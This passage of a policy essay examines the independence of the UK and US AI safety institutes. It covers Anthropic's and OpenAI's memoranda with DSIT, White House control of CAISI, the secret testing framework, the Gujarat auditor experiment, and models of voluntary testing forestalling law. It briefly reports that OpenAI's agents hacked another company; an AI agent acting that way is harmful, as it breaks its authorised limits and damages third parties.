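Safety gets less space than any other topic in DSIT's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one clause on UK AISI's work, and that clause presents reducing risks as a way to "enable the significant AI opportunities". The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) puts security last, after adoption and infrastructure. Only Google DeepMind's agreement promises access to models.

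The government published the Anthropic agreement on 14 February 2025, the day it announced UK AISI's new name and narrower focus. Critics can reasonably see the timing as a sign that ministers wanted the institute to fit a plan for growth. The timing isn't evidence that Anthropic asked them to end the institute's work on bias, and the memorandum contains no such request.

The department is now both Anthropic's customer and the parent of a body that tests the company's models. It chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the project that the safeguards and testing methods it develops with UK AISI influence how its Claude models are used in the public sector. The company could therefore use its cooperation with the institute to reassure the public about a product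 it was supplying to the institute's parent department.

A serious finding against Claude could then embarrass the minister who had approved the project, delay a service that officials had promised, or upset a company the government hoped would expand in London. Senior officials could therefore question an awkward finding more closely than a convenient one, even if no minister ordered the institute to change a report.

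The government's reliance on the companies' products strengthens the worry. Civil servants can already choose among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a document tool called Redbox, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* explains why regulators who depend on a company's tools might favour it in policy decisions. Using three suppliers weakens that pressure, because the government can replace one of them more easily. A customer also has good reason to want honest tests, especially of an assistant that will advise unemployed people.

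DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the most detailed protection. Under it, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts, and neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in future procurement. These terms protect rival suppliers but do not separate the officials who seek Google's investment from those who judge its models. A statutory body with its own budget and the right to publish would do more to separate these roles, wherever it sat in government.

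### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

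The experiment covered 473 plants. A lottery put 233 of them into a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

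Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from more honest firms. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

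The experiment tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, since an auditor who expects a check has more reason to report honestly.

Publicly funded institutes are already paid centrally, so UK AISI doesn't lose income when it reports a failure. Mint's argument that UK AISI lacks commercial conflicts rests mainly on this. But the law required a Gujarati plant to accept an audit, whereas an AI company can withhold its next model from UK AISI. A tester that depends on a company for access can therefore face the same pressure as one that depends on it for a fee. The institutes also lack regular checks by a second team, although UK AISI and CAISI sometimes test the same model.

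Private evaluators are closer to the old Gujarati system, because the company chooses who examines it. The Associated Press reported that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them. METR relies on donations and says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Even without a fee, the company still chooses the evaluator. Dario Amodei has recommended METR, and Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft's AI division, told Bloomberg's columnist that UK AISI would be a good candidate. Both suggestions may be sensible, but an evaluator that needs an executive's recommendation has a reason to stay on good terms with that executive.

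A reform modelled on Gujarat would make developers pay into a common fund and let a public body choose the evaluator. New York already plans to fund its new AI office through charges on developers, and no single company can withdraw that money after a bad report. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a frontier model and they specialise in different risks. There is also no agreed limit for most dangerous abilities, so two honest evaluators could use different methods and reach different conclusions. Repeat checks might be easier than in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a company can keep an exact copy of a model. An AI safety institute could rerun a random sample of a private evaluator's tests on that copy.

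## White House control of the US institute

Public funding makes an AI safety institute less dependent on the companies it tests but more dependent on the government. CAISI is especially dependent on the government because no law sets out its tasks. The president and the commerce secretary can rename it, give it new orders or appoint a new director at any time, and they did all three between June 2025 and November 2026. Companies and investors took different sides on several of these decisions.

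### The 2025 renaming

The institute's survival was uncertain early in President Trump's second term. Vice President JD Vance had just used the Paris summit to call for less AI regulation, and according to Fortune (2025), gutting the institute might suit an administration that put innovation first. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick instead kept the institute, removed "safety" from its name and made it industry's main contact in government.

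NIST (2025) described that role narrowly, as a way "to facilitate testing and collaborative research" on commercial AI systems, though it can sound like an invitation to lobbyists. CAISI also kept much of its earlier work. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its tasks included voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary security standards and unclassified tests for national security risks. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a move away from long-term risks and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

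The U.S. Department of Commerce said Lutnick was acting under Trump's direction, and no company is known to have asked for the change. But Trump's main AI advisers at the time, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were both technology venture capitalists, so the industry may not have needed to ask.

### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He left the job after four days. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. The company had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk.

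*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall, who had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

No official gave Burns's recent job at Anthropic as the reason for his departure, though a government could have good reasons not to let him oversee tests of his former employer's models. The department presumably knew where he had worked when it chose him, and it could have asked him to sell any shares in the company, as the British government did with Ian Hogarth. Nobody has reported that a rival company wanted him gone. If the feud was the reason, CAISI's next director had cause to worry about appearing too close to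 a company the president disliked.

### A deleted announcement and a cancelled ceremony

CAISI announced its new testing agreements online on 5 May. Six days later the page had disappeared, according to a Reuters story that ARY News carried as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House explained why at the time. The Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order on AI security. The officials may have wanted to settle which agency was in charge before CAISI publicised its own arrangements.

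Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his White House job. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

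He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The draft had let developers give the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before other early users received it. The signed order cut this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

This is the strongest evidence in the American case that named technology executives changed federal policy on testing. The president cancelled the ceremony within hours of their objections, and the new text gave testers a third of the original 90 days. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would still have to show that the public interest required the full 90. The executives' victory was also limited. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, called the order "a minor win for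 the tech industry", but thought Sacks had lost the larger fight because Trump signed practically the same document. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences.

### An order that left CAISI out

Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the signed order, EO 14409. Its testing system works as follows:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.
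- The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can share such a model with the government first, and the two together choose the "trusted partners" that get early access next.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. The agencies in charge must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. CAISI can therefore contribute only through its superiors. A national security memo from the same period also left CAISI out of a section on AI threats, according to the Journal. The new tests cover only hacking, not biological weapons or CAISI's other subjects.

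The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised an arrangement in which the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposed checks by federally funded research centres, whose contracts restrict outside work and which don't depend on AI developers for money. The checks would take extra time, but the agencies would keep the final decision.

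### The halt to publication

Within about a week of the signing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. Some saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over tests.

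OpenAI sided with CAISI. It talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the centre's testing and its relationships with leading developers. Sacks and other investors advising the president warned that overzealous tests could slow the release of models, whoever ran the tests.

The halt is hard to reconcile with the claim that CAISI simply serves industry, since officials imposed it while OpenAI, one of the main companies CAISI tests, was arguing for a larger role for the centre. But that position also suited OpenAI's own interests. Analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if security officials judged a model risky, so a familiar civilian tester was probably easier to work with. OpenAI also had little to fear from CAISI's public reports, because the centre had published none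 devoted to an American model since 2024.

Companies could take serious complaints to the cabinet instead of CAISI. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models in June, its contact was Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Lutnick then imposed the export controls that took the models off the market. Amazon may therefore have helped bring about severe action against another company by going to the cabinet, even though CAISI was supposed to be industry's main contact. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic".

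Fall resigned on 20 July, three months into the job. He was the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration gave no reason. Earlier that month, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software flaws, and named the Commerce Department, but not CAISI, as a participant.

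### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order required. It didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

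Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's case that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, without legislation or oversight from Congress. The White House replied that some tests might involve classified information. A spokesperson added that officials would not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone either, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

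The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the government's list:

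| Record | Pages | Date, 2026 | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal discussions |
| A draft executive order, which the government cited on the framework's legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential commercial information |

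The government cited commercial confidentiality only for the messages to the labs, because it had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists. It withheld the framework on other grounds. The list therefore offers no evidence that officials kept the framework secret to protect companies. It also shows that officials were clearing organisations for early access five weeks before they finished the framework.

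Officials could keep dangerous details secret without hiding everything. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argued that officials could safely publish the test criteria and the definition of a covered model. Otherwise, outsiders may suspect that political favouritism or punishment decided whether a model passed, which is plausible after the dispute with Anthropic.

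### Closer to the White House

In autumn 2026, around the time CAISI changed its name for the second time, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. TechRadar reported that it had 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a federal response. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments treated model safety as a matter for secrecy and presidential discretion, to the detriment of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

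By November CAISI had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own. Two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It's unclear who wanted this. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a fuller version of the same story, reported that critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please technology companies, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

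No one has shown that the White House has changed a CAISI finding, but CAISI had largely stopped publishing, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing. More may emerge in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate the White House's ties to industry.

### Do secrecy and self-policing suit companies better?

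Critics could argue that a weak CAISI serves companies better than an active one. A secret review produces no embarrassing public report, yet the company can still tell customers that the government examined its model. The voluntary accord of September 2026 leaves much of the checking to the companies, in what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by 31 January. A company that hires its own auditor has the same influence over it that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors before the experiment there.

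The argument is stronger for self-policing than for secrecy. The companies signed the accord willingly, as far as anyone knows, and as of November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. Secrecy has disadvantages for them as well as benefits. A company can't appeal to published criteria if officials treat it unfairly, and officials also help to choose its first customers. This arrangement may suit a company in favour with the president, but Anthropic's experience in June shows how quickly a company can lose that favour.

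The investors and executives closest to the president also have different interests from some of the main developers. In July, when Sacks criticised proposals to restrict Chinese models, he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate open-source competition. The restrictions would have helped both companies, so a policy that pleases him may hurt the firms that CAISI tests most closely.

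An institute that answers to the White House is only as independent of companies as the White House is. In May, Musk and Zuckerberg could appeal to the president, so they didn't have to influence CAISI's testers. A founding law that protected CAISI's director and its right to publish would make such appeals less useful, and would also protect a company that had quarrelled with the president.

### Britain's milder change

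British ministers also redirected their institute. Kyle announced UK AISI's new name and narrower focus at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He said the change would protect citizens from people who would use AI against democratic institutions. Thian reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that Kyle also expected it to increase public confidence in AI and help economic growth. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

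Critics thought the government had defined safety too narrowly. Commenters on the institute's announcement said it should also cover transparency, bias and data security. The Register, a technology news site, joked that Britons could enjoy their "biased, racist AI" as long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes. The new focus suited a government that wanted AI to speed up growth, but nobody has shown that a company asked for the change.

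Kyle ended UK AISI's work on bias openly and gave his reasons. The institute also kept publishing unwelcome results about named companies, which is a much better outcome than CAISI's. But a later minister could stop those reports just as easily.

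## Whether voluntary testing delays binding law

In July 2024 the British government promised to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 it had not published a bill. Critics think the AI safety institutes and the companies' pledges contribute to such delays, because politicians who can point to voluntary tests feel less pressure to pass a law. Economists have modelled how voluntary action by firms can forestall binding law by reducing demand for it, and when this is bad for the public.

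### How firms can offer just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000, wrote about pollution. Their model has three stages:

1. Firms decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily.
2. Consumers look at the cut and decide whether to campaign for a stricter rule. A campaign is expensive, since they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they go ahead, the firms lobby against them and the government sets a rule.
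3. The firms produce and sell their goods.

Consumers will campaign only if they value the rule they expect more than the voluntary cut plus the cost of the campaign. The firms can therefore prevent a campaign by offering less than a law would require.

Suppose a law on AI safety is worth 10 to the public and a campaign to win it costs 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies offer safety measures worth 6, the public gets the same gain without a campaign, so it has no reason to mount one and no law passes.

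| What happens | Value of the safety measures | Cost of campaigning | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public campaigns and wins a law | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Companies promise 6 and deliver 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Companies promise 6 and deliver 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The public loses nothing if the companies keep their promise. If they deliver only 3, the public is 3 worse off than if it had campaigned, and it may never find out.

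Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary effort is binding, as when a firm has already built cleaner equipment, so they leave out broken promises. A company's safety framework is much easier to undo, which makes an honest tester important. If an institute reports that the public got 3 instead of 6, people can still campaign, and companies that expect such a report have a reason to deliver the full 6. If the institute withholds the result, the public may settle for 3, believing it has 6.

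An institute can also change how much companies have to offer. If its published findings save campaigners research and cut their costs from 4 to 2, companies have to offer 10 − 2 = 8. But if politicians treat the institute as a reason not to legislate, and a campaign's chance of success falls to 60%, the expected gain from campaigning is 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2, and companies need to offer only 2. The critics are in effect saying that the institutes have lowered the offer in this second way.

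Some of the model's other results are less obvious:

- If campaigning costs more than a law is worth, firms offer nothing, because nobody threatens them.
- If campaigning is very cheap, firms may give up on voluntary measures and fight the law instead.
- Firms that coordinate can forestall a law in more situations than firms that act alone, since each would rather let its rivals bear the cost. A joint pledge like the one at Seoul is a way to coordinate.

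Under some conditions, both firms and consumers gain when voluntary cuts forestall regulation. But Maxwell and colleagues also find that the alternative, a lobbying contest, produces less pollution control than would be best for society, because each consumer has little reason to pay for a campaign that benefits everyone. Voluntary cuts can fall even further short, so the public may do as well as it could have by campaigning and still get too little protection.

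Their evidence comes from American factories. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, which suggests that firms cut more where they had more to fear from campaigners. A federal law had also begun requiring companies to report their releases, and the government published the figures. Nobody had collected the same data before 1987, so the effect of publication is hard to measure. Still, the episode suggests that voluntary effort works better when the public can see the results, and CAISI publishes very few results for American models.

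This model leaves out the harm caused by delay. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how firms, activists and a regulator act over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A few years' delay probably matters more in AI than in chemicals, because AI companies release more capable models every few months.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

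The model assumes that people will settle for a modest voluntary effort. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They ran experiments to see how voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules, responded when firms adopted voluntary environmental programmes.

Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government regulation. The result for officials matters most for the institutes, because it suggests that people inside government can be satisfied as easily as the public. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, so it should be weaker in AI, where several signatories of the Seoul commitments have published no safety framework.

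These experiments were about the environment, and they recorded people's answers to researchers rather than votes on bills. Voluntary action could also have the opposite effect, by persuading people that a problem is serious enough for a law. California's legislators did something like this when they cited the companies' safety frameworks as the starting point for SB 53.

Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on AI testing. The closest study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people in seven countries to choose between ways of regulating AI. On average they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. But it didn't test whether people want a law less once they hear that a government institute already tests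 the models.

Americans still want the government to have legal powers over AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 80% of adults wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. It also reports that 43% thought the rules proposed by AI companies were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Support for legal powers might have been even higher without the voluntary schemes. But voters are clearly not satisfied with those schemes, so if the schemes have delayed a law, they have probably done so by satisfying politicians.

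### The missing British bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the new Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for companies developing the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article from early 2026, the government was supposed to have a draft ready by the end of 2024 and a consultation was expected in late 2025, but neither appeared.

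Members of both houses asked several times whether UK AISI should have legal powers, and the answers became less and less encouraging:

- In a written answer of March 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark said the government would bring forward legislation and consult on it "in due course". She also promised to support and expand the institute.
- In July 2025 a member asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, didn't mention the institute at all. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", for example in a hospital or a bank.
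- In October 2025 Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research on serious risks when a member asked about binding functions. She again pointed to existing regulators and didn't promise a bill.

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill, as Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted. The government instead offered a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions when current rules slow them down.

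Peers challenged the decision in a debate on 4 June. Baroness Lloyd called UK AISI "world-leading" and said Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings (Hansard, 2026). Lord Harper, a Conservative, then asked her why the government had abandoned its commitment to legislate. She answered that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors, but she didn't claim that UK AISI had made the bill unnecessary.

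Her answer doesn't fit the original promise, which was about companies that develop powerful models. A hospital regulator can check how doctors use a model, but it can't examine the model before launch. UK AISI does examine models before launch, with the companies' permission. Its existence probably makes the missing law less noticeable, even if ministers never intended this.

Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, did use the institute as an argument against regulation. He said Anthropic's decision to let UK AISI evaluate Mythos showed that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first, and was not an argument for a new regulator. This is close to what the forestalling model predicts, because he treated a company's voluntary step as a reason not to make that step compulsory. But he wasn't in government, and most speakers wanted some kind of new law.

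Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, drew the opposite conclusion from UK AISI's success. He warned that a future government could close the institute overnight and said he had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body. In November, the Commons business committee called for a law and, according to the Society for Computers and Law, wanted ministers to use UK AISI's evidence to decide which risks society should accept.

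Pressure on ministers grew after OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July. A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but it was unlikely to progress without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, as reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

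On 19 October the government proposed an AI clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause will help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. Commentators disagree about how far it goes:

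- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish them if they refused. A developer could come under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model.
- Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a power to gather information after an incident in which somebody loses control of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

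Smith and Miller may be describing different parts of the same clause. If Smith is right, Britain could get compulsory model tests without passing an AI bill, but if Miller's description is complete, the clause helps officials only after something has gone wrong.

### Other explanations for the British delay

UK AISI existed before Labour promised a bill, so it didn't stop the party from wanting one. Something changed afterwards, but there is more evidence for several other causes than for the institute.

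Of the possible reasons for the delay, economic growth is closest to what ministers themselves said. Lloyd told peers that the approach to regulation "must enable innovation", and the bill that did appear in 2026 has growth in its title. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer who supports new rules, said in the same debate that Britain fears impeding growth.

American pressure is another plausible reason for the delay. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, which opposed strict rules. Trump's view had hardly softened by September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain also depends on access to American models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance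 of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. A minister who fears such delays has a reason to avoid imposing new legal duties on companies, whether or not an institute exists.

Domestic politics probably added to the delay. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In October, openDemocracy's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that struggled to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

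UK AISI then helped to change Burnham's mind. On 30 November he told MPs that the institute thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He had asked it to publish a letter setting out the risks, and according to 10 Downing Street he created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. One commentator quoted by The Week thought it took this letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get his full attention. The institute's findings made a prime minister more willing to act, which is the opposite of forestalling regulation. However, his main goal is an international agreement in November 2027, so a binding British law could still take some time.

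The evidence from Britain doesn't show that UK AISI delayed the bill, and no one has shown that a company used the institute's existence to persuade ministers to drop the bill. The critics' best evidence is that some politicians now cite the institute's work when they argue against a regulator.

### Testing in exchange for relief from state laws

OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 recommended a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, perhaps through a redesigned version of what is now CAISI. Companies would share what they knew and give access to their models where appropriate, and in return they would get relief from state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year.

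In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat frontier model developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI argued that companies shouldn't have to satisfy overlapping sets of rules. Under this proposal, a voluntary agreement, whose terms the public couldn't read, could have replaced a legal duty. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later, and it contains no general exemption for companies that have an agreement with CAISI.

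In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, put forward a draft bill that also linked a three-year block on state AI laws to $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its 2026 budget. CAISI could test far more models with that money, but the money alone wouldn't let it demand a model or publish an unfavourable report. If the block covered laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the public would give up enforceable duties in exchange for better voluntary tests. In the worked example, the public would be giving up a law it had already won, so companies would have to offer the full 10 to leave it no worse off.

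The push for federal preemption did not begin with CAISI or depend on it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year block on state AI laws with no testing scheme attached, and the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. That defeat may have taught supporters to offer something in return for preemption, including money for CAISI.

Ordinary politics also explains the lack of a federal AI safety law. Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though there is no privacy testing institute that could delay one. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority, and his June 2026 order on model tests ruled out compulsory licences. The Democrats' victory in the November elections might change what Congress will pass, but Trump can still veto bills.

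### What companies and investors asked for

The forestalling model treats an industry's firms as alike. The AI companies' requests have differed from the start, and OpenAI's have changed several times.

| Company or group | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models; opposed California's SB 1047 | Proposed voluntary federal tests with relief from state laws | Called for mandatory federal rules in September |
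| Anthropic | Said the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs | Opposed the ten-year block on state laws; endorsed SB 53 | Called for mandatory testing in June |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice | Signed the voluntary White House accord in September |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed SB 1047 | Helped fund a political group that fights state AI rules | Still a backer of that group |

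OpenAI's 2025 proposals are the best evidence that a leading developer tried to use an institute to avoid binding law. Its later support for mandatory federal rules is hard to reconcile with a fixed plan to keep testing voluntary. But by then California, New York and Illinois had passed laws, so OpenAI faced state regulation even without a federal law, and it may have preferred one federal law to several state ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed the voluntary White House accord that month, and he had personally helped fund the same political group as Andreessen Horowitz.

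Anthropic's record is weaker evidence that voluntary testing delays binding law. It supported a state law while OpenAI was asking for an exemption, and it asked for compulsory tests in the month the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's models. It may still expect to gain from such tests, since it already has long experience working with both institutes.

Trade groups can want a strong institute without wanting to avoid a law. techUK asked for a larger budget for UK AISI, but some of its members do not build frontier models, so any new duties on developers would probably not apply to them.

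Companies do not seem to dominate the written evidence that American regulators receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the sources cited in public comments on US AI policy. Businesses cited less evidence of every type than other commenters and relied mostly on websites. More than half of all commenters cited their own work. The study therefore places the risk of what it calls information capture in a few organisations that repeatedly submit their own research, rather than in industry as a whole. But public comments are only the visible part of lobbying, and a company with direct access to a cabinet secretary has less need to cite evidence in them.

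### The laws that passed anyway

Several governments have passed binding laws since the first institutes opened. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and South Korea passed an AI law within weeks of opening an institute. In 2025, California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act. In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to do so. California and New York had both dropped that requirement, so voluntary schemes didn't stop a third state from going further.

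These laws show that an institute doesn't make legislation impossible, but some are weaker evidence than they seem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any institute existed. The American laws came from states, which have no institutes, so a governor can't take credit for CAISI's tests as a British minister can for UK AISI's. State legislators may also have acted partly because Congress hadn't.

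A federal AI bill that had been before Canada's parliament since 2022 died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended parliament while his party chose a new leader. The suspension ended every unfinished bill. The government had opened its AI safety institute two months earlier, but the timing was a coincidence and isn't evidence that the institute stopped the bill.

There are too few similar countries with and without AI safety institutes to test fairly whether voluntary testing delays binding law. The UK and the US have voluntary institutes and no national law on frontier models, but both governments also put growth or competition with China ahead of new rules. The EU and South Korea passed laws and gave their testing bodies a legal basis, but they may be more willing to regulate.

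### Whether mandatory rules would favour large firms

Even when companies ask for mandatory rules, critics can suspect them of wanting to keep out smaller rivals, as Stigler's theory would predict. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that such companies can "convert public fears into private moats", and Lord Young raised the same worry in the Lords. A safety test costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a small developer would pay more per customer.

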